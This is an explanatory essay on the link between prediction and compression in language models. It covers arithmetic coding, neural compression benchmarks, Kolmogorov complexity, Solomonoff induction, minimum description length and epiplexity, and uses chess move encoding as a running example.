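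The small transformer compresses Wikipedia well but more than doubles the size of the images, because it gives low probabilities to the bytes that occur in them. Chinchilla wasn't trained on images either. Delétang and colleagues credit its success on images to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without changing the parameters. A model with this ability could detect, for instance, that neighbouring pixels in a patch tend to have similar values.

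The speech result is narrower than it seems, because Delétang and colleagues cut the recordings from 16 bits per sample to 8, a quality at which hardly anyone distributes audio. Long and colleagues tested Llama 2, a text-trained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on full-quality audio, and it compressed less well than FLAC on every 16-bit and 24-bit collection. On speech from the same audiobook collection, FLAC shrank the files by a factor of 1.74 and Llama 2 by 1.64. Transformers that Long and colleagues trained on audio beat FLAC at 16 bits but not at 24, perhaps because much of the extra detail at 24 bits is unpredictable noise.

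All these figures leave out the size of the model. As Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, someone who receives a file compressed with a neural network can't decode it without the network's parameters. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. If they are included, Delétang and colleagues' gigabyte of data grows to about 14,000% of its original size. The sender and recipient can reuse the model for other files, but they would need to exchange terabytes of data before the savings made up for its size.

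Small models can compress better than standard compressors even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of data, then used them to compress a gigabyte from other sources. The best one reduced audio to 49% of its original size, parameters included, compared with 54% for FLAC. Unlike Chinchilla, these small models did not beat standard compressors on kinds of data missing from their training. A more recent system, described in Tacconelli's *Nacrith* (2026), shrinks 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7 megabytes with a small language model and some simpler predictors, but its model file takes up about 500 megabytes, five times as much as the original text.

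The principle of minimum description length includes a model's parameters because they affect whether the model amounts to a shorter description of the data. Measuring how well the model predicts new text doesn't require counting them.

### From a compressor back to a predictor

Any lossless compressor implicitly defines a probability model, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) notes, because it gives shorter codes to some data than to others. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text with gzip. They added each possible next byte to a passage in turn, compressed the result, and measured how much longer the compressed file became. A byte that added k bits got a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. They drew a byte at random according to these weights, added it to the passage, and repeated the process.

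When gzip was given about 2,000 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, one of its continuations began "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof Lo". Chinchilla continued the same passage with "she may choose which title to use", followed by more about peerages. Gzip does poorly partly because much of its saving comes from pointers to repeated phrases, and a test that adds one byte at a time largely misses that saving.

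Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that a good compressor yields a good predictor when it is monotone, or order-preserving. If you sort a set of texts in dictionary order, their compressed versions are in dictionary order too. Gzip doesn't have this property, but arithmetic coding does, because it lays messages out along the line alphabetically. In the example above, every message that begins with A lies to the left of every message that begins with B.

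For order-preserving compressors, the equivalence is almost exact:

- A predictor whose expected loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the minimum gives an order-preserving compressor whose average output is within δ + 2 bits of the minimum.
- An order-preserving compressor whose average output is within δ bits of the minimum gives a predictor whose expected loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the minimum.

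The minimum is the entropy in both cases, and the 2 bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding. Both conversions are efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length.

Arithmetic coding provides the first conversion. For the second, Mazor and colleagues start by feeding random bits to the decompressor, which turns it into a text generator. A text with an n-bit code comes out whenever the first n random bits match that code, so it appears with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. The shorter a text's code, the more often the text appears.

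To find the probability of "sat" after "the cat", a program also needs to know what share of the random strings produce texts that begin with "the cat", and what share produce texts that begin with "the cat sat". An arbitrary compressor could scatter those strings among more possibilities than any computer could check. An order-preserving compressor puts each set in a single block, just as a dictionary keeps together all the words that begin with "cat". The program finds the two ends of each block by repeatedly halving the range in which they can lie, then divides the size of the "the cat sat" block by the size of the "the cat" block to get the probability of "sat".

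This method also avoids a weakness of the gzip experiment, which made a new approximation at every step. Suppose each token is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, but whole-bit code lengths force the predictor to treat the two values as equally likely. The error adds about 0.029 bits per token, or about 290 bits over 10,000 tokens.

### Texts that are easy to compress and hard to predict

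Without order preservation, the conversion can fail completely if one-way functions exist. A function is one-way if a computer can calculate it quickly, but no efficient program can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions. Their existence is widely believed but unproven, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science.

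If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Mazor and colleagues consider a source whose texts each consist of such a string followed by its seed. Suppose the string has 2,000 bits and the seed has 1,000.

A compressor can discard the first 2,000 bits and keep the seed, because the decompressor can rerun the generator to recover them. The result is 1,000 bits long, which equals the entropy, so no code can do better. But a next-bit predictor works from left to right, and the pseudorandom string comes first. If an efficient program could predict that string much better than chance, it could also distinguish it from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. The predictor therefore needs about 1 bit to encode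 each of the 2,000 bits, twice the length of the whole compressed file, before it reaches the seed.

For this source, an efficient and optimal compressor exists, but no efficient predictor comes close to the minimum loss because of the order of the text. If the seed came first, a predictor would incur a loss of 1,000 bits on the seed and could then calculate everything else. Mazor and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if even a slightly weaker kind of one-way function doesn't exist, any efficient compressor for a source that a computer can efficiently sample yields a predictor that is nearly as good.

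They suggest that the lack of order preservation explains why predictors built from ordinary compressors have done so poorly. That may be part of the reason, but gzip would generate poor text even with a perfect conversion. It compresses Wikipedia to about 2.6 bits per byte, compared with 0.7 for Chinchilla, and no conversion can add knowledge of English that gzip's code doesn't use.

### What the equivalence leaves open

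Code length depends on the probabilities a predictor assigns, regardless of how it arrives at them. For example, two models could predict the answers in a file of sums of three-digit numbers, one by adding the numbers and the other by looking up each answer in a table of all the possible sums. Both give the correct digits a probability of 1, so an arithmetic coder produces the same compressed file with either model. Telling the models apart would require examining how they work, comparing their sizes, or testing them on four-digit numbers.

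Calling a language model a compressor doesn't show that it lacks understanding. In Shannon's guessing game, the predictor was a person who understood the language, and the game was still a compression scheme. When Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", he meant the problem of transmitting a message accurately. A telegraph has to work whether or not the message means anything, but a reader may still use the message's meaning to guess the next word.

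The equivalence between prediction and compression doesn't show that a good compressor understands anything. An arithmetic coder can shorten English considerably using just a table of letter frequencies. Researchers have found that models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but this is an observation about particular models and doesn't follow from the theorems.

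The equivalence between prediction and compression is also less informative about assistants than about base models, because reinforcement learning can make a model worse at compressing ordinary web text while making it more likely to produce correct solutions.

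## Is learning a form of compression?

Someone who recognises a long string of digits as the decimals of π can replace it with a short program that prints them. In this case, finding the pattern amounts to finding a shorter description. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have built a theory of learning on this idea, which explains why a learner that compresses its data can expect to predict new data. But the theory gives strange results for a program that taught itself chess, and a recent attempt to repair it measures learning by something other than how much the data can be compressed.

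### The shortest program

Surprisal depends on a model's probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity needs only a string and a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look patternless. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. At most one string in 1,024 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string.

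The complexity of a string depends on the language, but between any two universal languages it differs by at most a fixed amount. Either language can run programs written in the other if they come with an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the string. For a gigabyte of text, this difference hardly matters. But a language could have a one-letter command that prints *Hamlet*, and in that language *Hamlet* would have almost no complexity. As Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, the difference between two languages can be as large as you like if you choose them after fixing the string.

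No program can work out K(x) for every x. Running all the short programs to see which ones print x doesn't work, because some never stop and no general method can pick those out. A compressed file puts an upper limit on K(x), but a shorter program may still exist.

### A predictor built from all programs

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used program length to make predictions. Suppose you have seen a string x and want to predict the next bit. Solomonoff takes every program whose output begins with x and gives it a weight of 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The sum of these weights is Solomonoff's prior:

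M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit after a string x is 1 is M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). After 010101, a short program that repeats "01" forever has a lot of weight, and it predicts a 0. A program that prints 010101 and then only 1s also fits, but it is longer and so has less weight. The predictor therefore gives higher probability to continuations that leave the whole string easy to compress.

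Suppose the data come from a source μ whose probabilities some program can compute. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, gives the standard result that this predictor's total expected squared error over an infinitely long sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. If that length is 100 bits, the limit is about 69, so the expected error must approach zero as the sequence continues.

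No computer, however fast, can run this predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the underlying reason in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at every step and output whichever bit it rates as less likely. The resulting sequence follows a simple rule, since its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. Yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it receives. Every learner that a computer can run therefore fails to learn some simple patterns. Which patterns it can learn depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another.

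### Minimum description length

Statisticians use a more modest version of the idea. They choose a set of models and a way of writing them down, then prefer the model M that gives the data D the smallest total

L(M) + L(D given M)

L(M) is the number of bits for the model, and L(D given M) is the number of bits for the data once the receiver has the model. This is the principle of minimum description length, or MDL.

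Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Recording the flips directly takes 1,000 bits, one per flip. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9, each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, for a total of about 469 bits. The receiver also needs the bias to decode the flips. Specifying one of 32 evenly spaced values takes 5 bits, and using the nearest, 29/32, adds only a third of a bit to the encoded flips compared with using exactly 0.9. A more precise value would take more bits than it saves, because 1,000 flips determine the bias only to within about a percentage point.

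| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | About 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin with a bias of 0.9 | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Coin with one bias after heads and another after tails | 10 | About 468 | About 478 |
| List of all 1,000 results | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The third model can describe everything the second can. But if the flips don't influence each other, its extra setting takes 5 bits to state and saves less than a bit on average. The list fits the flips perfectly but doesn't compress them.

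The same trade-off may help to explain how children learn grammar. They mostly hear correct sentences, and people rarely tell them which sentences would be wrong, so it's unclear how they learn what the language forbids. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) proposes an explanation based on description length. A grammar with an extra restriction takes more bits to state, but it wastes no probability on the sentences it rules out, so the sentences people do say get shorter codes. If the restriction takes 50 bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per sentence, the savings equal the added length after 500 sentences. With enough input, an ideal learner's predictions are guaranteed to match the language as closely as you like, but its grammar may still differ from the one that produced the sentences.

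### Why short descriptions predict new data

If 1,000 people each guess the results of 10 coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get nine or more right. That person is still no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss correctly. Similarly, a learner that searches through many models risks picking one that fits the data only by chance. This risk is smaller for models with short descriptions because there are few of them, with at most 2ᵏ models described by k bits. A model with a short description that fits a lot of data is therefore unlikely to fit it by chance.

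This argument gives a bound on generalisation, that is, on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n )

where k is the length of the model in bits and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, a model of 100 bits can do at most 6 percentage points worse on new data. For a model of 10,000 bits the figure is 59 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

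Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a related bound in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory. The bound applies to a network that learns several tasks at once, and k is the length of a joint code for what the tasks share and what is particular to each. Tasks with a lot in common have a short joint code, so learning them together gives a better guarantee. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

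The learner has to fix the language for describing models before seeing the data. Otherwise it could pick a model that fits the data by luck and then invent a language that describes that model in one bit. The new data must also come from the same source as the old. The bound is only useful if some short model fits well, which depends on the source of the data. If the training labels are random, the learner finds no such model and has no useful guarantee.

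Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's theory. If a mixture of predictors gives one of them a weight w, the mixture's total surprisal never exceeds that predictor's by more than log₂(1/w) bits. This holds however the weights are assigned. A mixture that favoured some complicated sources over simple ones would still learn every source on its list, but with different starting weights. So the theory shows that a learner succeeds quickly if its language happens to have short descriptions for the kinds of things that occur, but it gives no independent proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

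### Can billions of parameters be a short description?

Language models are smaller than their training data, though a large neural network doesn't look like a short description of anything. At 2 bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at around 4 bytes of text per token, take up about 60 terabytes. Even uncompressed, the parameters are between 1% and 2% of the size of the text.

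The objection has more force for networks that have more parameters than training examples, as many image classifiers do. Writing out the parameters is wasteful, however, because the receiver can produce them by training. This method is called prequential coding:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, which a short program can set up.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it.
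3. Both train their copies on that batch in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this with every further batch.

The number of bits sent is the sum of the batches' surprisals, each measured just before the network trains on that batch. This sum is the area under the training loss curve. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network, even though the sender never transmits the network's parameters.

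The method also works for the coin. Suppose the predictor estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2), which starts at one half. Encoding all 1,000 flips then takes about 474 bits, almost the same as the two-part description, but the sender never states the bias. If the predictor had used its final estimate from the start, the flips would have taken 469 bits, so having to learn the bias added about 5 bits.

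Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied the method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They showed that image classifiers with far more parameters than training examples still compressed the labels of their training data. Earlier coding methods had compressed the labels poorly, so the networks had seemed worse at compression than they were.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) uses compression to derive guarantees, called bounds, on how well language models perform on new text. A bound is vacuous if it allows a model to do no better than chance, as earlier bounds for such large networks did. Lotfi and colleagues trained models in a restricted way, so that a short code could describe how the trained network differed from its random starting point. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800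 million parameters. Larger models had shorter codes and better bounds, which Lotfi and colleagues took to disprove the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. That conclusion goes a little far, because although the bounds do show that these models learned something that carries over to new text, a model can do that and also store more passages as it grows.

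These guarantees also held only for models that wrote ungrammatical text, as the follow-up paper *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) acknowledges. The earlier proof counted each document as one example, so n was small and the code had to be extremely short. The new proof counts each token instead and gives non-vacuous bounds for pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

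Ordinary training lowers the surprisal of the data and has no term for the length of the model, so it's not obvious why the result should be compressible. One likely reason is that networks learn simple patterns first. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found this in small experiments where a network had to learn mappings of different complexity. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, propose training objectives for transformers that account for the length of the model.

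### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei's proof turns a trained model into a family of programs. For a text x, each program consists of the arithmetic code for x, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed that determines how the model continues the text. They build the model into the universal computer, so its parameters add nothing to the programs' length. Every program in the family outputs a string that begins with x and so belongs in Solomonoff's sum, M(x). The family's total weight, M̄(x), therefore can't exceed M(x). When the loss falls, the code for x gets shorter and M̄(x) rises.

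This is less informative than it sounds, because the construction works for any predictor. A 2-gram model can also drive an arithmetic coder, and improving it would also raise the total weight of its programs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a lower bound can keep rising without ever getting close to M(x). They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper openly assumes that M̄(x) is already close to M(x). That assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Building the parameters into the computer also exploits the choice of language, as does the one-letter command that prints *Hamlet*.

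Zenil and colleagues add that minimising the loss makes a model reproduce the probabilities in its training data, whatever they are, and that the loss does not weight programs by length. They accept that a network might still learn to predict in something like Solomonoff's way, so they tested 26 versions of open language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of digits produced by a set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of predictors that gave this counter a weight of 0.1 could never fall more than log₂(10) = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, even the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, while the median was 36.5 and the worst 128.

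Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the counter a smaller weight. The others kept falling further behind. Part of the shortfall arose because the models gave some probability to characters that never appear in such sequences, which is sensible for a model trained on ordinary text, where long runs of digits are rare. The test is therefore good evidence against Wan and Mei's claim as stated, but weaker evidence about how the models would handle patterns in text. Zenil and colleagues also favour a rival method, which estimates complexity by running very large numbers of small programs.

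"Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks" argues that a network trained on sequences from many different sources would minimize its loss by predicting as a Bayesian mixture of those sources does. The mixture weights each source by how common it was in training and how well it fits the sequence so far. In small experiments, trained networks came very close to the exact mixture. If the training sequences came from running random programs, the ideal mixture would approach Solomonoff's prior. With human text, the mixture covers only the kinds of processes that produced the text.

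Even this holds only near the training data. Transformers that matched the exact mixture on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while the exact method worked as well as before. The review also cites work in which leading language models violated a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet. It seems fair to describe a base model as an imperfect Bayesian mixture over the sources of human text. Solomonoff's predictor covers every computable source, and nothing suggests that language models come close to that range.

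### Knowledge that adds no information

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. It became superhuman, and its network holds many megabytes of parameters. But the rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short. Together with a random seed, they make up a short program that outputs the parameters if run long enough. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the trained network therefore contains almost no information beyond the rules.

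Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that the theory leaves something out. They describe three apparent paradoxes, in which a theorem or a common inference from it conflicts with practice:

- **A deterministic calculation can't add information.** Yet AlphaZero gained a great deal from calculation alone, and developers improve language models with text that other models wrote.
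- **The order of the data makes no difference to the total information.** In symbols, H(X) + H(Y given X) = H(Y) + H(X given Y). Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left.
- **A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them.** Yet predicting the data may call for ideas that the process never used.

Finzi and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the observer has unlimited time to compute. Their alternative keeps the two-part description but admits only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

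|P| + expected surprisal of the data under P

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T. The expected surprisal of the data under P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. For the biased coin, the epiplexity is the 5 bits for the bias plus the length of a simple coin-flipping program, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits.

Epiplexity belongs to the theory of compression because the learner is still looking for the shortest total description. But it measures what the learner has learned by the bits in the model, not the bits saved on the data. A player who has to move within minutes needs the knowledge in AlphaZero's parameters, and can't use the short program that trains AlphaZero instead, because there isn't time to rerun the training.

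Pseudorandom strings show why the time limit matters. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of 1,000 bits into a million. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is little more than 1,000 bits, because the generator and the seed can reproduce it. An observer who lacks the seed can't find it within the time limit, and has to treat the output as a million bits of noise. Assuming that such generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy, which measures randomness, is close to the full million bits, while the epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, stays close to a small constant.

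### How simple rules can require a complex model

Other short rules do produce something to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step. Each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

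| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Hardly falls | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life works similarly on a two-dimensional grid. Its rule fits in a few lines, but it produces recognisable objects, such as blocks that stay put and "gliders" that travel diagonally. An observer with enough time can predict a distant state by applying the rule repeatedly, but one with too little time for that does better to learn what the objects are, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Describing these objects and their behaviour takes a longer program than the rule itself, so the observer with less time ends up with the more complex model.

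Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, but an experiment with rule 54 supports the idea. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. The direct models did better with little computation, and their epiplexity grew as they learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped, probably because these models had learned to apply the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, where the underlying rules would take far too long to run.

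A model can also need a skill that played no part in producing the data. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities of each symbol following each other symbol. The program had the whole table, but the model received only part of it, along with the sequence. To predict well, the model had to use that part and infer the rest from the sequence so far, an inference the program never had to make. The trained models reached the loss that requires both skills.

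### The same chess games in a different order

The most direct test of whether lower loss means more learning used records of chess games from the website Lichess. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information. A model can work out the final position from the moves simply by updating the board after each one, but when the position comes first, it has to infer how the game might have gone.

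The models that saw the position first had a higher loss, so they were worse compressors of the same games. They also had a higher epiplexity, except at small budgets, where the two versions were similar. Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. Both did equally well at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but the position-first models were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

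This result is a counterexample to the idea that the better compressor has always learned more, but the explanation is less certain. Both new tasks begin with a position, and only the position-first models had practised working from a complete position to something else. Familiarity with the format could explain part of their advantage, though it would then be odd that it didn't help with the puzzles.

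Results from other kinds of data support the same conclusion. Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for web text, chess games and small pictures. The pictures contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Web text had the most epiplexity, which fits the experience that models gain broader abilities from training on text than on images.

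### Objections to epiplexity

The estimates are rough. The definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, but the experiments could cover only neural networks. The easier estimate, from prequential coding, is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues concede that it isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result needn't be a bound on anything. It could also overstate how much structure the data contains, since a network that takes longer to find the same pattern leaves a larger area.

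A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network. The sender uses bits only to convey where the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. This gives a proper code for the trained student, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the prequential method. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones. The two methods mostly rank similar data sets in the same order, though this isn't guaranteed.

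Experimental estimates of epiplexity for natural data also grow much faster than the theory guarantees. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist if one-way functions do, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, so doubling the length of the data adds at most a constant number of bits to the guaranteed amount.

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't mean the learner has gained anything useful for a given task. A network could learn a lot of structure from chess games and be no better at arithmetic.

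Epiplexity also depends on more than the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises, which can teach a risk model a lot even if a short deterministic program generated them. If the learner also receives the program's code, the epiplexity of the same data can fall sharply, because little is left to discover. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, want to measure how much a machine learns per joule of energy. They use epiplexity only as "empirical scaffolding" because it is new, and ask researchers to report the coding method and computing budget with every figure.

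## Why would the best predictor of moves have to understand the game?

A record of chess games takes far fewer bits if the program that compresses it contains the rules of chess. From this fact people have built an argument that a good enough predictor must understand whatever it predicts. For a network that reads the moves of a game and predicts the next one, the argument has five premises:

1. The lowest possible loss requires the right probabilities in every position that comes up.
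2. There are far more positions than any machine could store.
3. The shortest procedure that gives the right probabilities keeps track of the board and applies the rules.
4. Training finds something close to this procedure.
5. To have this procedure and use it is to understand the game.

The premise about the lowest loss is mathematical and follows from the formula for expected code length. The premise about storage rests on a counting argument and the size of real computers. The premise about the shortest procedure is also mathematical, but nobody has proved it, and no general method can show that a program is the shortest that does its job. The premise about what training finds is empirical, and researchers study it by looking inside trained networks. The last premise is philosophical. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, come close to accepting it, since they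 define understanding as having a mental model that enables prediction, but they deny that understanding and compression are the same thing.

### What the rules are worth in bits

A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so a code that names the two squares takes 6 + 6 = 12 bits. (A pawn that reaches the far side needs slightly more, because the player chooses a new piece for it.)

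Most of those 4,096 pairs of squares are illegal in any position. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and picking one takes log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 bits. The Chess Programming Wiki gives an average of 5.11 bits per move for a code that picks among the legal moves, measured on a sample of human games. That code rounds every move up to a whole number of bits, so arithmetic coding would take somewhat fewer.

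The chess website Lichess goes one step further. Lichess' *Developer update* describes how the site stores its games:

1. The program lists the legal moves in the current position. The maximum seems to be 218.
2. It ranks them by plausibility. Promotions come first, then captures. Moves that put a valuable piece on a square defended by a pawn go down the list, and moves towards good squares, such as those near the centre, go up.
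3. It stores the rank of the move that the player chose, with short codes for the ranks that players choose often.

White's popular first move 1. d4 takes 3 bits. The program that reads the file needs the position of every piece to list the same moves in the same order, so it replays the game from the beginning. Lichess held 680 million games in March 2018 and expected the new format to save about 70 gigabytes, or about 100 bytes a game. The developers had considered ranking the moves with a full chess engine, but the program has to handle thousands of games per second.

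*The Lichess Game Compressor's Analysis of Game 1*, Marco Cognetta's tongue-in-cheek post about the 2024 world championship, gives an average of about 4.4 bits a move for this scheme. The ranking therefore saves at most about 0.7 bits a move beyond what the rules save. The two championship players' moves averaged 4.98 and 5.21 bits, about as much as a bare list of legal moves would take. One knight move took 14 bits because the program ranked it 47th out of 49.

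*Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move* (2024) first describes a code that uses neither the rules nor the position and takes 9.5 bits a move. A version of the Lichess scheme with better rankings and arithmetic coding takes 3.7. The 3.7 figure applies to openings, where players' choices are more predictable than later in the game.

Neural networks rank moves better than hand-written rules do. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that Maia 1100, an older network that predicts the moves of fairly weak players, had a perplexity between 5.05 and 6.01, depending on the level of the players. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so it gives the number of equally likely moves that would be as hard to predict. Maia 1100's loss was therefore between 2.3 and 2.6 bits a move, and Maia-2's was lower.

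| What the code uses | Bits per move | Bits for a game with 40 moves by each player |
|---|---|---|
| The two squares | 12 | 960 |
| A hand-made code that ignores the position | 9.5 (openings) | – |
| A list of about 35 legal moves | 5.1 | 410 |
| Lichess's ranking of the legal moves | About 4.4 | 350 |
| Maia 1100's probabilities | 2.3 to 2.6 | 190 to 210 |
| A probability of 1/2 for every move played | 1 | 80 |

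Going from 12 bits to 5.1 takes only the rules and the position. Everything below that depends on which legal moves people prefer.

### The best predictor need not be the best player

People make mistakes, so a predictor of human moves has to predict mistakes. Suppose 30% of beginners overlook a particular threat to their queen. The best predictor then gives a total probability of 0.3 to the moves that lose the queen. A program that drew its moves from these probabilities would lose its queen as often as beginners do.

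*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a network based on AlphaZero but built to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Its top prediction matched the person's move up to 52% of the time, far more often than the top choices of strong chess engines did. AlphaZero owes much of its strength to tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, but adding tree search to Maia tended to make its predictions worse.

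*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) used one design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess, but trained separate networks for the two tasks. Maia-3, which takes both players' ratings as part of its input, predicts 57.1% of human moves. Another network, trained for strength, was used in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that then beat the long-time champion Stockfish in several computer tournaments. No predictor will get near 100%, because the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

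Cognetta made a program that chose its moves by Lichess's ranking, and it never won a game. The program applied the rules perfectly, but the ranking is a crude guide to the moves humans play and a worse guide to good moves.

Good prediction can still lead to good play. If different people make mistakes in different positions, the most popular move in each position may be sound, and a program that always plays it could do better than most of the players it learned from. But in the argument, "understanding the game" has to mean following the board, the rules, and whatever about the players affects their choices, rather than playing as well as possible. Some of a strong player's skills also help with prediction, since spotting a threat helps to predict who will overlook it.

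### Low loss and the lowest loss

The premise that the model gives the right probabilities holds only when its loss is at the minimum. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it gives 1% of its probability to illegal moves. This raises its loss by −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits per move, which is hard to notice in a loss of more than 2 bits. Yet a program that drew its moves from this model would make at least one illegal move in 55% of 80-move games.

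Missing a rule that seldom matters raises a predictor's average loss even less. The *en passant* rule, for example, lets a pawn capture another pawn that has just advanced two squares, but only on the next move. If missing this rule adds 5 bits of loss on one move in a thousand, the average loss rises by 0.005 bits. Positions that never come up in the data add nothing to the loss, so a perfect score on human games would not guarantee sensible predictions for pieces scattered at random.

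A network can therefore reach a very low loss without having learned the rules completely. The possible size of the gaps shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, but the people who train networks don't know the minimum for human chess, so they can't tell from the loss alone how large the gaps could still be.

### Why a lookup table won't do

There are 69,352,859,712,417 ways to play the first ten half-moves of a chess game (five moves by each side). If no two of the 680 million games on Lichess in 2018 had opened the same way, they would have covered about one in 100,000 of these sequences. A large data centre could store a table with a row for each sequence. But each further half-move multiplies the number of rows by about 30, and by the twentieth half-move the table would need more than 10²⁸ rows.

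People play some sequences of moves more often than others, so a table works well for popular openings. Monroe and colleagues leave the first ten moves of each game out of their test positions because a model can easily memorise them. After those moves, most games reach positions that nobody has played before, and a table has no entry for them. The 4-gram model had the same problem with Shakespeare.

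A table indexed by position instead of by sequence would be smaller, since many sequences lead to the same position, but it would still need roughly 10⁴⁴ rows. To find the right row from a list of moves, the program would first have to work out the position, which means tracking the board.

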